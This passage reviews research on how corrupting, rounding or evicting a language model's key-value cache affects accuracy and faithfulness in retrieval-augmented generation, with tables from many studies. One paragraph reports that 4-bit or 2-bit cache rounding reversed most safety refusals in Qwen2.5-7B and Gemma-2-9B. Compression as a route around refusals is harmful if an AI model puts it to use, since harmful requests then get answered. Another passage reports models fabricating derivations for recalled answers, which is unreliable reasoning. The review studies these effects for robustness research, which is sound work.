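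The first version takes this as a sign of resilience and suggests that feedback from the environment corrects errors in the cache. AutoGPT's success rate was already zero and could not fall, so its result is uninformative. The ReAct result is compatible with resilience, but the perturbations were mild, at 0.5% noise or 1% zeroing, and the paper warns that the low baseline may hide some damage. These results don't show that agents tolerate corruption better than RAG does, because the agents were not tested with the noise that ruined performance on SQuAD.

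The tests of defences have a similar problem, because the corruption caused no loss for a defence to prevent. The researchers tried periodically clearing the cache, randomly masking some of its entries, and smoothing attention over time. On MRPC, a task in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-2 Medium both scored 60.0% under corruption, with each defence and with none. A model that gave the same answer to every pair would also produce identical scores throughout. The researchers tested each defence against a different perturbation but tested the unprotected models only against zeroing, so the masking and smoothing defences have no matching control. Gemma-7B scored 0.0% even without corruption, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between its tokens and the labels.

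### What changed in the revision

In October 2025, Hossain and colleagues called defences promising and wrote that they offered partial robustness. In the revised version of the paper, from January 2026, they considered these defences "insufficient as standalone safeguards". They also stopped describing cache corruption as a "credible and general threat model for modern transformers" and now propose it as an experimental model for further research.

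The revised abstract goes beyond the data on agents. It states that perturbations after retrieval can destabilise "grounding and action selection", although no agent's success rate changed. The first version concluded nearly the opposite, that agents were inherently resilient and that RAG and single-turn generation were much more sensitive.

### Independent evidence

The HotpotQA test does not appear to have a published replication. Deng and colleagues provide some independent support for the SQuAD result. Their model also lost nearly all its ability to recall facts from SQuAD passages when strong noise corrupted the keys of one layer, which makes a collapse under strong noise believable.

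Milder faults in a real cache do far less damage on average. When Huang and colleagues injected memory faults directly into the KV cache, accuracy fell by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect also differed greatly between neighbouring layers. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8 and 73.3% with faults in layer 9. Results from a single layer, such as those for SST-2 and SQuAD, may therefore depend heavily on the choice of layer.

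*From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) reports a better controlled test of cache corruption. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in the cached values of a system prompt, the standing instructions that many requests share, while Qwen3-8B answered trivia questions. Repeated runs without a flip always gave identical outputs, so they could attribute any difference to the flip. In their larger question set, a flip changed about 0.5% of the answers that had been correct and made about 0.3% wrong. The wrong answers still followed the required format and looked like ordinary mistakes. However, the test did not measure faithfulness to retrieved evidence, because the corrupted cache held instructions and the model had no documents to draw on.

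Asad and colleagues come closest to running the missing experiment. They measured both accuracy and faithfulness on 300 HotpotQA questions with a decoder-only model, but the corruption they studied was rounding error from compressing the cache.

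## Is retrieval-augmented generation more sensitive than single-turn prediction?

The idea that cache corruption hurts RAG in particular comes from Hossain and colleagues, who conclude that RAG systems showed "pronounced sensitivity" where they store the evidence. But the largest loss they measured was on SQuAD, a single-turn task. Their RAG test used a different metric and an unstated amount of noise, and they never ran the same questions with and without retrieval.

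The model computes the same keys and values from a prompt whether a retriever or a person assembled it, so using a retriever cannot by itself make an answer more sensitive to corruption. RAG can be more sensitive only because of what its prompts tend to contain and what its questions require. Its answers may depend on a few tokens, its caches may be long, and the model may have to combine several passages. Corruption would do less visible harm if several passages state the same fact or if the model can answer without the passages.

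### Answers that depend on a few tokens

Under the same strong noise, SQuAD performance fell much further than accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment task. In SST-2, many words usually indicate the same sentiment. If a reviewer calls a film dull, lifeless and tedious, a model that loses one of these words can still classify the review as negative. A SQuAD question asks for one particular span, and a model that loses it can't recover the answer from the rest of the passage. Since neither task has a retriever and only SQuAD has evidence in the prompt, the difference suggests that dependence on evidence matters more than retrieval does.

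It is only a suggestion, because the two tasks also differ in input length and in how well a guess would score.

Accuracy can collapse just as completely on a task with no documents. The blog post *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* replaced randomly chosen cache entries while two Qwen2.5 models solved 100 school mathematics problems. When random noise replaced 2% of the entries, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 87% to 2%. Each solution depends on the few numbers in the problem and on the intermediate results that the model adds to the cache as it writes. Sensitivity therefore seems to depend on whether the answer needs particular cached tokens, regardless of their source.

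The kind of damage mattered at least as much as the amount. The same model still solved 50% of the problems when 30% of the entries were replaced by entries from unrelated prompts, but only 5% when 30% were replaced by zeros. A comparison between RAG and single-turn prediction therefore has to use the same kind and amount of corruption in both.

### Rare changes that are usually harmful

Yamamoto and Matsuura's bit-flip study shows how much the answer can depend on the measure used. They tested Qwen3-8B on trivia, programming problems (MBPP+) and multiple-choice reasoning questions (MMLU-Pro). Each flip hit one of 30 random places in the cache of the 96-token system prompt and changed the number stored there by a quarter to a half. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly without a flip.

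| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The TriviaQA figures come from 2,160 questions that the researchers had held back to test hypotheses from an earlier round. TriviaQA was about ten times as sensitive as MMLU-Pro when measured by the share of changes that did harm, but about one-twelfth as sensitive when measured by the chance that a flip made a correct answer wrong.

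Response length probably explains much of this. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so it rarely changes, but when it does, the new answer is usually a different one. An MMLU-Pro response can run to 1,024 tokens, with many places where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. A flip can easily reverse one of these near-ties. The model then words its reasoning differently but usually still reaches the same letter. If this is right, a RAG system that gives short factual answers should behave like the trivia test, and one that writes long reports should show many changes, most of them harmless.

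Two of the figures need some correction. Automatic scoring counted "Tamar River" as wrong where the reference answer was "Tamar". When the researchers read the answers themselves, they put the harmful share for trivia at 47%. On MMLU-Pro, 303 of the 659 harmed responses lacked the closing tag that the instructions required, so a simple format check would catch them. Processing the questions in different batches also made 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro answers wrong, even with no flip.

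Almost all the harm occurred on questions that the model already answered inconsistently. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question without any fault and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the trivia set and accounted for all 204 cases of harm. On MMLU-Pro, they made up half the set and accounted for 627 of the 659 cases.

This finding can help predict how retrieval would affect sensitivity, although none of the tasks used retrieval. A clear passage could lead the model to give the same answer every time to a question it otherwise answers inconsistently, making the system less sensitive than the model alone. Passages that conflict or only hint at the answer could make it more sensitive. Researchers could check this without injecting a fault by counting how many questions the model answers inconsistently with and without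 the passages.

The study also shows how a fault in the instructions could reach the evidence. Some requests computed the keys and values of their own text after the flip, so the flip affected those too. Other requests reused keys and values computed before it. The flip made 0.31% of correct trivia answers wrong in the first group and 0.16% in the second, but on MMLU-Pro there was no clear difference in harm between the groups. In a RAG system that places retrieved passages after a shared system prompt, the passages would be part of the request's own text.

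### Damage to the cache and damage to the weights

Huang and colleagues compared faults at different stages of inference on 13 tasks, none of which involved a retriever, using three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They flipped one bit in each trial, either in a weight or in the result of a calculation, and ran ten trials per question.

On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a faulty calculation lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points if it occurred while the model filled the cache, 2.9 points if it occurred while the model chose the first token of the answer, and 0.1 points if it occurred later. The first token matters so much because it is often the whole answer to a multiple-choice question. In RAG, a short answer may be almost as vulnerable to a fault at the first token, but such a fault leaves the stored evidence intact.

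Huang and colleagues report their largest accuracy losses as 4.25% for multiple-choice tasks and 5.01% for tasks in which the model writes code or solves mathematics problems, but these are percentage points because each is a difference between two accuracies. On HumanEval, a programming test, average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4%, a loss of about 12% of the correct answers. The losses are averages over runs with exactly one fault each, so they measure the harm per fault rather than the harm a user would see in practice.

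Faults placed directly in the KV cache lowered scores by at most 0.78 points on ARC, less than faults in the weights during prefill, which lowered scores by 1.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. This is plausible because every token in the prompt passes through a faulty weight, while a faulty cache entry belongs to one token in one layer.

Stored evidence may still be vulnerable. The ARC prompts contained ten worked examples before the question, so most random flips in the cache must have hit text that the model could do without. A flip in the only passage that names Utzon's birthplace could do more harm. The study's closest match to an evidence task is BoolQ, which pairs each yes-or-no question with a passage. Weight faults during prefill lowered scores by 1.7 points on BoolQ, compared with 1.4 on ARC and 1.9 on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. If the BoolQ prompts included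 the passages, evidence made little difference to the effect of these faults.

Evidence in the prompt can even protect an answer when the weights are damaged. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) deleted more and more weights from models with up to 33 billion parameters and measured what share they could delete before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

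| Task | Weights deleted |
|---|---|
| Questions without documents | 30–40% |
| Questions with supporting text in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Questions with text that contradicts what the model learned | 70% |

Supporting text seems to help because finding a fact in the prompt needs fewer intact weights than recalling it. Having the fact in both the prompt and the weights doesn't explain the benefit as well, because the models tolerated the most deletion in the last row, where the weights hold a different answer from the one counted as correct.

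With a corrupted cache, the order should reverse, and answers to questions with documents should be affected more. Those answers depend on information in the cache, whereas a question without documents leaves little in the cache to damage and is answered from the weights, which are intact. This follows from how the model works, but Jin and colleagues did not corrupt any caches, so their results do not test it.

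### Longer prompts

A long cache could make the same error more harmful, because attention is divided among more tokens. Suppose the token that holds the answer has an attention score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the answer gets 96% of the attention. An error that lowers its score to 9 reduces this to 89%. With 16,000 other tokens, the same error reduces the answer's share from 58% to 34%. Real scores vary much more than this, but the example shows why an error that is harmless in a short prompt may be harmful in a long one.

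The best available comparison of short and long inputs is *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025). It tested how well five models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, could find facts hidden in long texts. At 8,000 tokens, rounded models did about as well as the originals. At 128,000 tokens, rounding to 4 bits lowered the average score across the models by up to 23 percentage points, while 8-bit rounding lowered scores by less than 5 points on the main English test.

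However, the researchers rounded the models' weights, not their caches. One of the five methods, FP8, also rounded activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Rounding the weights changes the keys and values, so it corrupted the evidence representation in the sense used here. But it also changes the queries and every later calculation, and the test cannot show which change did the harm. Mekala and colleagues suggest that the harm could also come from rounding errors in the encoding of each token's position, which build up over a long text.

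The results also differed widely between models, which length alone cannot explain. On a version of the test in 26 languages, one 4-bit method lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised the score of the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B by 0.6.

The benchmark has no retriever, although its designers describe the task as retrieval. The model receives one prompt that already contains the fact, as in SQuAD. So if length increases sensitivity, it does so in single-turn prediction too. Length would matter little for a RAG system that puts five 100-word passages into its prompt, since these total fewer than 1,000 tokens, but it could matter for one that supplies whole reports or books.

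Longer prompts can be less fragile. Huang and colleagues increased the number of worked examples before each ARC question from none to ten and injected faults as the model chose its first token. Accuracy under these faults rose from 78.5% to 81.8%, while accuracy without faults hardly changed. The examples presumably helped because each one repeated what kind of answer to give, which extra passages on unrelated subjects would not do.

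### Combining passages

The opera house question needs both passage A and passage B. Suppose each passage independently has a 90% chance of remaining usable after some corruption. The model then has both in 81% of cases. If instead each passage stated the full answer, the model would need only one, and it would have at least one in 99% of cases. The same retriever and number of passages can thus make an answer more or less fragile, depending on whether the passages complement or repeat each other.

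Repeating a fact helps less when damage to its copies is not independent. A bit flip changes one cache entry, so a second copy of the fact survives, but rounding affects the whole cache and may corrupt both copies.

There is little direct evidence on whether retrieval-augmented generation is more sensitive than single-turn prediction. Asad and colleagues found that 4-bit caches reduced faithfulness more as the number of passages rose from one to five, but they tested only three passage counts, so the trend could be chance (p = 0.12). Adding passages also made the prompt longer and introduced more irrelevant text, and the study had no condition without documents.

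### What the model already knows

Parametric knowledge can completely hide the loss of evidence. Two studies of search systems show that how much it can hide depends on the questions, although both rounded the numbers used for searching and did not change the answering model's cache. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) reports one model's accuracy without documents and with passages known to contain the answer, on three sets of questions, including BioASQ, on biomedicine, and SciFact, on whether scientific claims are true.

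| Questions | No documents | Correct passages supplied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 19% | 68% | 49 points |
| Natural Questions | 31% | 74% | 43 points |
| SciFact | 59% | 81% | 22 points |

A fault that made every passage unreadable and did no other harm would lower accuracy by 49 points on BioASQ and by 22 on SciFact, although the model would have lost all its evidence in both cases. A tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the SciFact system was more robust, even though none of its remaining correct answers would be grounded.

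Corruption can also do more harm than removing the evidence. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, noise in the cache pushed accuracy far below the level the model reached when the passage did not contain the answer. The model can reliably fall back on its own knowledge only if it can still read the question and write an answer despite the corruption.

A small change in accuracy can also hide harm, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 15.1% of 2,255 questions correctly without passages and 42.7% with them. Rounding the search model by the simplest method lowered accuracy with passages by 1.5 points, to 41.2%, but changed 731 answers. Of these, 106 went from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right, and most of the rest were wrong both times or right in different words. These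 answers changed because the model received different passages, but gains can offset losses in the same way when the cache is corrupted.

### Another meaning of "single-turn"

In research on conversation, "single-turn" means that the user asks the whole question at once, so a RAG system can also be single-turn. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) compared single-turn questions with conversations in which the user reveals the same information bit by bit. For example, a user might first ask for a city, then add that a certain architect was born there, and then that this architect designed the Sydney Opera House. They turned 750 questions into such conversations and ran them with ten models and seven retrieval methods.

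With retrieval that searched using all the user's messages so far, the average F1 score fell by 5.1 points, a relative loss of 11.7%. Without retrieval, it fell by 4.0 points, a relative loss of 17%. RAG lost more points but a smaller share of its score, and neither figure shows that retrieval makes conversations more fragile. Answers also became less consistent, as the gap between a question's better and worse runs widened from 13.4 to 19.7 points.

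Some of the loss occurred because the retriever found different passages for the reworded question. But the conversations still scored 11.6 points lower when the system had retrieved every supporting passage both times. Handa and Azad corrupted no caches, so the models failed to put sound evidence together. Anyone who tests cache corruption in a chat system would have to subtract this loss to avoid attributing it to the corruption.

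### An experiment that would decide the matter

Nobody appears to have compared the two directly by asking the same model the same questions with the same corruption and varying only the text before the question. If the condition without evidence used only the bare question, the cache would be much shorter, so there would be less to corrupt and any difference could be due to length. Replacing the evidence with unrelated passages of the same length solves this problem, and an additional run with the bare question would show whether those passages distract the model by themselves.

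The experimenter would corrupt the cache after prefill, at the same positions in each condition, leaving the weights and text intact. The results should distinguish the explanations as follows.

| Text before the question | If dependence on evidence matters | If retrieved prompts are fragile for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passages | Few correct answers become wrong | Few correct answers become wrong |
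| Supporting passages, chosen by hand | Many become wrong | Some become wrong |
| Supporting passages, found by a retriever among others | About as many become wrong | More become wrong |

The last two conditions should be compared only on questions for which the retriever found all the supporting passages. Otherwise, bad retrieval would look like sensitivity to corruption. If the retrieved prompts still did worse, the cause would have to be the distractor passages or the order of the text. The experimenter could confirm this by adding the same distractors to the prompts chosen by hand.

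Questions that the model can answer without documents need a separate analysis. The model may still answer these correctly without using the passage, so only changing the evidence would show whether its answers still depend on the passage. On the remaining questions, a loss of evidence should directly reduce accuracy. In both groups, the experimenter should count the answers that change as well as those that become wrong, because the two measures ranked trivia and MMLU-Pro so differently.

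The test would have to be larger than most tests so far. If corruption made 10% of correct answers wrong in one condition and 15% in another, two separate samples would need about 690 questions each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same questions in both conditions could reduce that number. Repeating the test with rounding, bit flips and entries from other prompts would also be useful, since a result for random noise alone might not hold for the faults that real systems have.

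## Does compressing stored evidence weaken grounding?

Operators of RAG systems often corrupt stored evidence deliberately to shrink the cache, either by rounding its numbers (quantization) or by deleting some of its tokens (eviction). So far, rounding to 8 bits has done almost no harm to faithfulness. Rounding to 4 bits did much more harm, but in a model that is unusually sensitive to it. Eviction made summaries less faithful, and the effect grew as researchers deleted more of the cache.

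### How rounding loses information

A cache normally stores each number in 16 bits. To use fewer, the software takes a group of numbers and sets evenly spaced levels from the smallest to the largest. It then replaces each number with the label of the nearest level. Eight bits can label 256 levels, and four bits can label 16. For each group, the software also stores the lowest value and the spacing between levels, so that it can turn the labels back into approximate numbers.

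The example group −1.00, 0.25, 0.55 and 2.00 has a range of 3, so a step is about 0.012 wide at 8 bits and 0.2 wide at 4 bits. The last two columns of the table replace 2.00 with 29.00.

| Original number | 8 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits, with 29.00 in the group | 4 bits, with 29.00 in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
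| 2.00 or 29.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 29.00 | 29.0 |

The large number stretches the range to 30, so each 4-bit step is 2 wide. Both 0.25 and 0.55 then come back as 1.0. At 8 bits they remain distinct, but with larger errors than before.

In many models, the largest numbers in every key sit in the same few components, or channels. Rounding in smaller groups limits the damage, because each large number then makes the rounding coarser for fewer others. Another remedy is to group the numbers in each channel across many tokens, so that large numbers share a range only with other large numbers. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports that this per-channel rounding preserved accuracy better in two Qwen-based reasoning models with very large key biases.

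### Task scores before faithfulness

Early work on quantized RAG measured only task performance. In *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024) rounded the weights of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 4 bits. The models predicted a user's product ratings from that user's earlier reviews and wrote titles for a scholar's papers using that scholar's earlier papers.

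Quantization barely lowered OpenChat's scores in most conditions, and the researchers concluded that small quantized models can work well in RAG. LLaMA2's losses grew with the number of documents. Its score for titles fell by 0.6% without documents, 9.7% with one, and 16.8% when documents filled its context window. Mistral's score on the same task never fell by more than 1.1%.

These scores measure how closely the output resembles the person's own rating or title, so they don't show whether the output was faithful to the documents. The rounding also affected every calculation in the model, not just the stored evidence.

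### Answers that lost their support

Asad and colleagues rounded only the cache and scored faithfulness separately from correctness. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 300 questions from HotpotQA and 300 from RGB, a benchmark that includes both useful and distracting passages. For each question, the model read one, three or five passages. They then stored the cache at 16, 8 or 4 bits, converted it back to 16 bits and had the model answer from it. They kept the documents, prompt and decoding method the same, and confirmed that storing and reloading the cache without rounding made no difference.

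An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, and as faithful if the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that the passages supported it. Two automatic measures served as further checks on faithfulness, though they agreed with each other only partly. With 8 bits, correctness and faithfulness both stayed close to their original levels. The table shows what changed with 4 bits.

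| Change from the 16-bit cache to the 4-bit cache | RGB | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer became wrong | 133 | 117 |
| Wrong answer became correct | 10 | 24 |
| Correctness unchanged, answer less faithful | 231 | 173 |
| Correctness unchanged, answer more faithful | 24 | 31 |

In Asad and colleagues' results, 91% of the faithfulness changes on RGB were negative, as were 85% on HotpotQA, so their abstract's figure of over 90% is true only of RGB. They also describe these as answers that "remain factually correct", but the comparison includes every answer whose correctness did not change, including some that were wrong both times. We therefore can't tell from the counts how many correct answers lost their support.

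The counts must also combine the three retrieval depths, because 398 RGB answers changed (143 in correctness and another 255 in faithfulness) from only 300 questions. If the counts cover all 900 comparisons on each benchmark, about 31% of the RGB answers with unchanged correctness became less faithful and 3% became more faithful. For HotpotQA, the figures are 23% and 4%.

Combining the depths makes the result look more certain than it is. The significance test was McNemar's, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. It treats every comparison as independent, but each question can appear three times. The result still holds if every question behaved identically at all three depths. The HotpotQA data would then amount to about 58 losses and 10 gains, a split that chance would produce about twice in a billion tries. The published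 significance level for HotpotQA, p < 10⁻³⁰, is also too strong, since the counts combined across depths give about 10⁻²⁴.

The larger uncertainty is whether the model relied on the evidence. The judge compared answers with passages, which measures how well the passages support the answers. Asad and colleagues infer that the model was "no longer using the retrieved evidence", but they did not change the passages to see whether the answers would change. The model may have answered from its weights, or it may have relied on the cache and misread it. For example, it could correctly say that Utzon was born in Copenhagen but add a date that belongs to someone in a neighbouring passage. That answer would depend on the evidence, but the evidence would only partly support it.

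### Distractors, more passages and lost refusals

On RGB, 4-bit rounding did more harm when more of the passages were distractors. With the number of passages fixed, the estimated loss of faithfulness (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.22 higher when all the passages were distractors than when none were. The effect was statistically significant with three and with five passages. This fits the idea that small errors matter most when other passages compete closely with the evidence for attention. But each added distractor also replaced a useful passage, so the model had fewer statements of the fact to use.

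The harm also seemed to grow with the number of passages, although that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.12). An automatic detector flagged more answers as hallucinated with the 4-bit cache than with the 16-bit one. On RGB, the gap grew from 9 percentage points with one passage to 26 with five, and on HotpotQA it grew from 5 to 25.

Rounding also made the model decline to answer less often. Given one HotpotQA passage, it declined 51.3% of questions from the 16-bit cache but only 31.7% from the 4-bit one. HotpotQA questions need at least two passages, so declining was often the right response. Some of the new guesses contained the reference answer, which inflated the accuracy score and could have made this fault look like an improvement to someone who checked only accuracy.

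The cause may lie outside the evidence, because the rounded cache also contained the system prompt. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2026) shows that compression can make a model completely ignore some instructions. If the system prompt included an instruction to decline when the passages were insufficient, rounding may have weakened that instruction.

Some of the corruption was visible in the output. With five passages, the 4-bit cache produced empty or endlessly repeating answers for up to 6% of RGB questions and 3% of HotpotQA questions. A simple check would catch these answers.

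### Would other models suffer as much?

Qwen2.5-7B is hard to compress with 4-bit rounding. In some of its layers, the largest key channels are more than 250 times the median, according to *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026). Simple 4-bit rounding raised the model's perplexity to 18,079. Storing the outliers separately lowered it to 9.69, at an average of 4.42 bits per number. *KVTuner* (2025) also found that most of the model's layers are sensitive to low-precision keys.

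Asad and colleagues used a separate range for each group of 64 channels, which is gentler than simple rounding but may not have been enough. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) classify groups of 64 as an unreliable remedy for Qwen. They measured how often rounding made a model comply with harmful requests that it had refused with an unrounded cache. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 90.3% of these requests at 4 bits. Gemma-2-9B complied with about 1% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

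Xu and colleagues also rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer reversed 68.8% of refusals. Deng and colleagues had found the first layer of a smaller Qwen model similarly fragile when they added noise to its cache. Refusing a harmful request is different from staying faithful to a document, but the contrast between models suggests that repeating the audit on Gemma might show far less harm at 4 bits.

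Some newer methods do well at even lower precision. In *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026), five models with 2-bit caches found every fact planted in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. But when a single fact is planted in unrelated text, few other passages resemble it. On a broader set of eight retrieval tasks in *WUSH-KV* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with a 2-bit cache fell from 97% at 4,000 tokens to 57% at 128,000. It stayed close to the accuracy with an unrounded cache only up to 8,000 tokens.

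Compression can also leave accuracy intact when the task needs no documents. *UltraQuant* (2026), which presents 4-bit caches for AI agents, reports that one variant scored 83.84% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same as the unrounded cache. These three tests measured recall or accuracy, not faithfulness.

### Deleting the evidence

Eviction removes whole tokens but leaves the remaining keys and values at their original precision. SnapKV, a common method, keeps the earlier tokens that receive the most attention from the last part of the prompt. In the opera house example, the query gave 57% of its attention to "Copenhagen", 35% to "Sydney" and 8% to another token. If the software deletes "Copenhagen", the share for "Sydney" rises to 82%, and nothing in the calculation indicates that the answer is missing.

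The loss may be only partial, because each head can keep a different set of tokens, and the keys and values of later tokens may already contain some information about the deleted one. *Back from the Future* (2026) uses this by deleting tokens that a model can predict from the text after them. The paper also warns that a crucial fact that appears only once may be deleted before anyone asks about it, because it attracts too little attention.

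In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on artificial passages, deleting 10% to 90% of the key-value cache. They measured what share of the tokens in the answer had been deleted from every attention head. Moderate deletion did little harm to simple recall. On short biographies, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept F1 scores above 90 until about 40% of the cache was gone. Performance fell at lower deletion levels on questions that required several linked facts. Near 90% deletion, hallucinations and the share of answer tokens missing from every head both rose sharply in all five models.

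When operators compress documents in advance, the software must choose what to keep before anyone has asked a question. Kumar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Fetch*, tested this on 18 tasks, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions. With one-eighth of the cache, the eviction method KVzip retained 67% of the full cache's performance in Qwen3-4B, 54% in Ministral-3-8B and 17% in Qwen3.5-9B. With one thirty-second of the cache, it retained 8% or less in all three models.

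One remedy, VerKV, keeps the complete cache in cheaper memory. At each step it estimates the error caused by the missing tokens and fetches some of them if the estimate is too high. With one-eighth of the cache on the graphics processor, it retained 91% to 100% of full performance and fetched 2% to 10% of the cache for each generated token. Its error bound covers the sum of the attention weights and assumes that the missing tokens' scores are estimated accurately. It does not guarantee that the documents support the answer.

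Another newer method, *AnchorKV* (2026), retained at least 60% on every task in its main comparison. The eviction methods fell below 16% on tasks that required finding facts among distractors or combining information from the whole text.

Deleting tokens can also help. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) reports that selective eviction sometimes beat keeping the full cache, and suggests this is because the evidence competes with fewer distractors. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also saw occasional gains at moderate levels of deletion, mainly when the model had the questions before the software chose what to delete. An eviction method that reliably removed distractors would make a RAG system more accurate, but distractors are difficult to recognise before the question arrives.

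Some systems go further and give the model a few vectors in place of each document's text. *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how a vector can "overflow" when it has to represent too much. The vector then no longer carries enough information to answer the question and acts like noise, even though the original document is unchanged.

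### Unfaithful summaries

The clearest evidence that eviction reduces faithfulness comes from summaries. In *Anchoring the Cache*, Fu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters summarise government reports and collections of news articles. They used another language model, Claude 3.7, to check what share of each summary's statements were unfaithful to the source. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on news articles with SnapKV.

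| Size of the cache kept | Unfaithful statements |
|---|---|
| Full | 19% |
| 1,024 tokens | 37% |
| 256 tokens | 61% |
| 128 tokens | 72% |
| 64 tokens | 83% |

The figure for the full cache can be calculated from the other four figures and the percentage increases that Fu and colleagues report for them. They describe the worst result, with 64 tokens, as 3.36 times the baseline, but the rate increased by 336%, to about 4.4 times the baseline.

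No model could write a detailed, faithful summary of several news articles from only 64 retained tokens. The result for 1,024 tokens is more informative, because the rate of unfaithful statements had already nearly doubled. ROUGE, a common score for word overlap with a reference summary, is a weaker sign of this problem. Between 1,024 and 64 tokens, it fell by about a quarter, from 26.7 to 19.6, while the rate of unfaithful statements more than doubled.

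Summaries became less faithful towards the end even with a full cache, and eviction made this worse. To find out why, the researchers measured how much each attention head attended to the source and to the summary written so far. Heads that specialise in finding facts in the source kept attending to it when the cache was full. With a small cache, they attended more to the summary so far, so an early mistake could lead to later ones.

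The proposed remedy, HalluKV, selects a fifth of the heads for their importance in finding facts and removes the summary's own tokens from their caches, so these heads can attend only to what remains of the source. The researchers added HalluKV to HeadKV, an eviction method that gives more of the cache to important heads. The rate of unfaithful statements, averaged over all cache sizes and both kinds of document, changed as follows:

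| Model | SnapKV | HeadKV | HeadKV with HalluKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.9% | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 37.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 56.2% | 28.5% | 29.1% |

HalluKV helped both Llama models but made almost no difference to Qwen2.5, and Mistral v0.2 did slightly worse with it. Switching from SnapKV to HeadKV helped far more in every case. HalluKV cannot restore evidence that eviction has deleted. With 64 tokens, 56% of Llama-3-8B's statements about the news articles remained unfaithful.

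The summaries did not involve a retriever, but a RAG system that writes long answers from several documents does much the same task. A system that answers in a few words has less room to drift, although it can still lose the only passage it needs.

### Correct answers with broken reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer add their own intermediate steps to the cache as another kind of evidence. Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, tested whether compressing these cached steps damages the justification for an answer. Qwen3-8B first wrote out its reasoning with a full cache. The researchers then compressed the cached reasoning, left the cached question intact, and had the model write its final response. A judge model assessed the reasoning in that response separately from the answer.

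| Cache of the reasoning | AIME mathematics problems solved | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4% | 4.3% |
| Rounded to 2 bits (KIVI) | 67.4% | 4.5% |
| 256 tokens kept (SnapKV) | 50.0% | 65.5% |

With SnapKV, the model often recalled the answer and then fabricated a derivation for it. Ai and colleagues conclude that keeping every token matters more than keeping precise numbers. However, the two methods did not save the same amount of memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 2 shrinks the cache to about one-eighth of its size, while keeping only 256 tokens shrinks it further whenever the reasoning exceeds about 2,000 tokens, as it often does. The conclusion still has some support, because flawed reasoning on AIME remained more common with the eviction methods even when they could keep up to 8,192 tokens.

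Rounding also did harm on some tasks. On GPQA, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose from 42.3% with the full cache to 55.5% with KIVI. On questions about 32,000-token texts, the task closest to RAG, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 64.3% with KIVI and to 59.5% with SnapKV. It is unclear whether those texts were part of the protected question. If they were, the evidence was intact, and the model lost accuracy because it could no longer use its notes on that evidence.

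The hidden damage on AIME also depends on the model having worked out the answer before compression began. When the researchers compressed the cache while the model was still reasoning, the damage was clearly visible in its score. The model solved 17 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems with a full cache and 8 with SnapKV. The reasoning was flawed for 2 of the 17 correct answers and for none of the 8.

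## Does reusing separately computed document caches weaken grounding?

Reusing separately computed document caches makes answers much less accurate when a question depends on several documents. The loss is usually smaller when one document is enough. Researchers have mostly measured how well answers match a reference answer, so it is largely unknown whether the answers also become less faithful to the documents.

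### Why operators reuse caches

A RAG system spends most of its time on prefill. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 17,000 prompt tokens and fewer than five answer tokens per question on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts. Prefill took 96% of the time. The same documents come up for many questions, so an operator can save work by storing the documents' caches.

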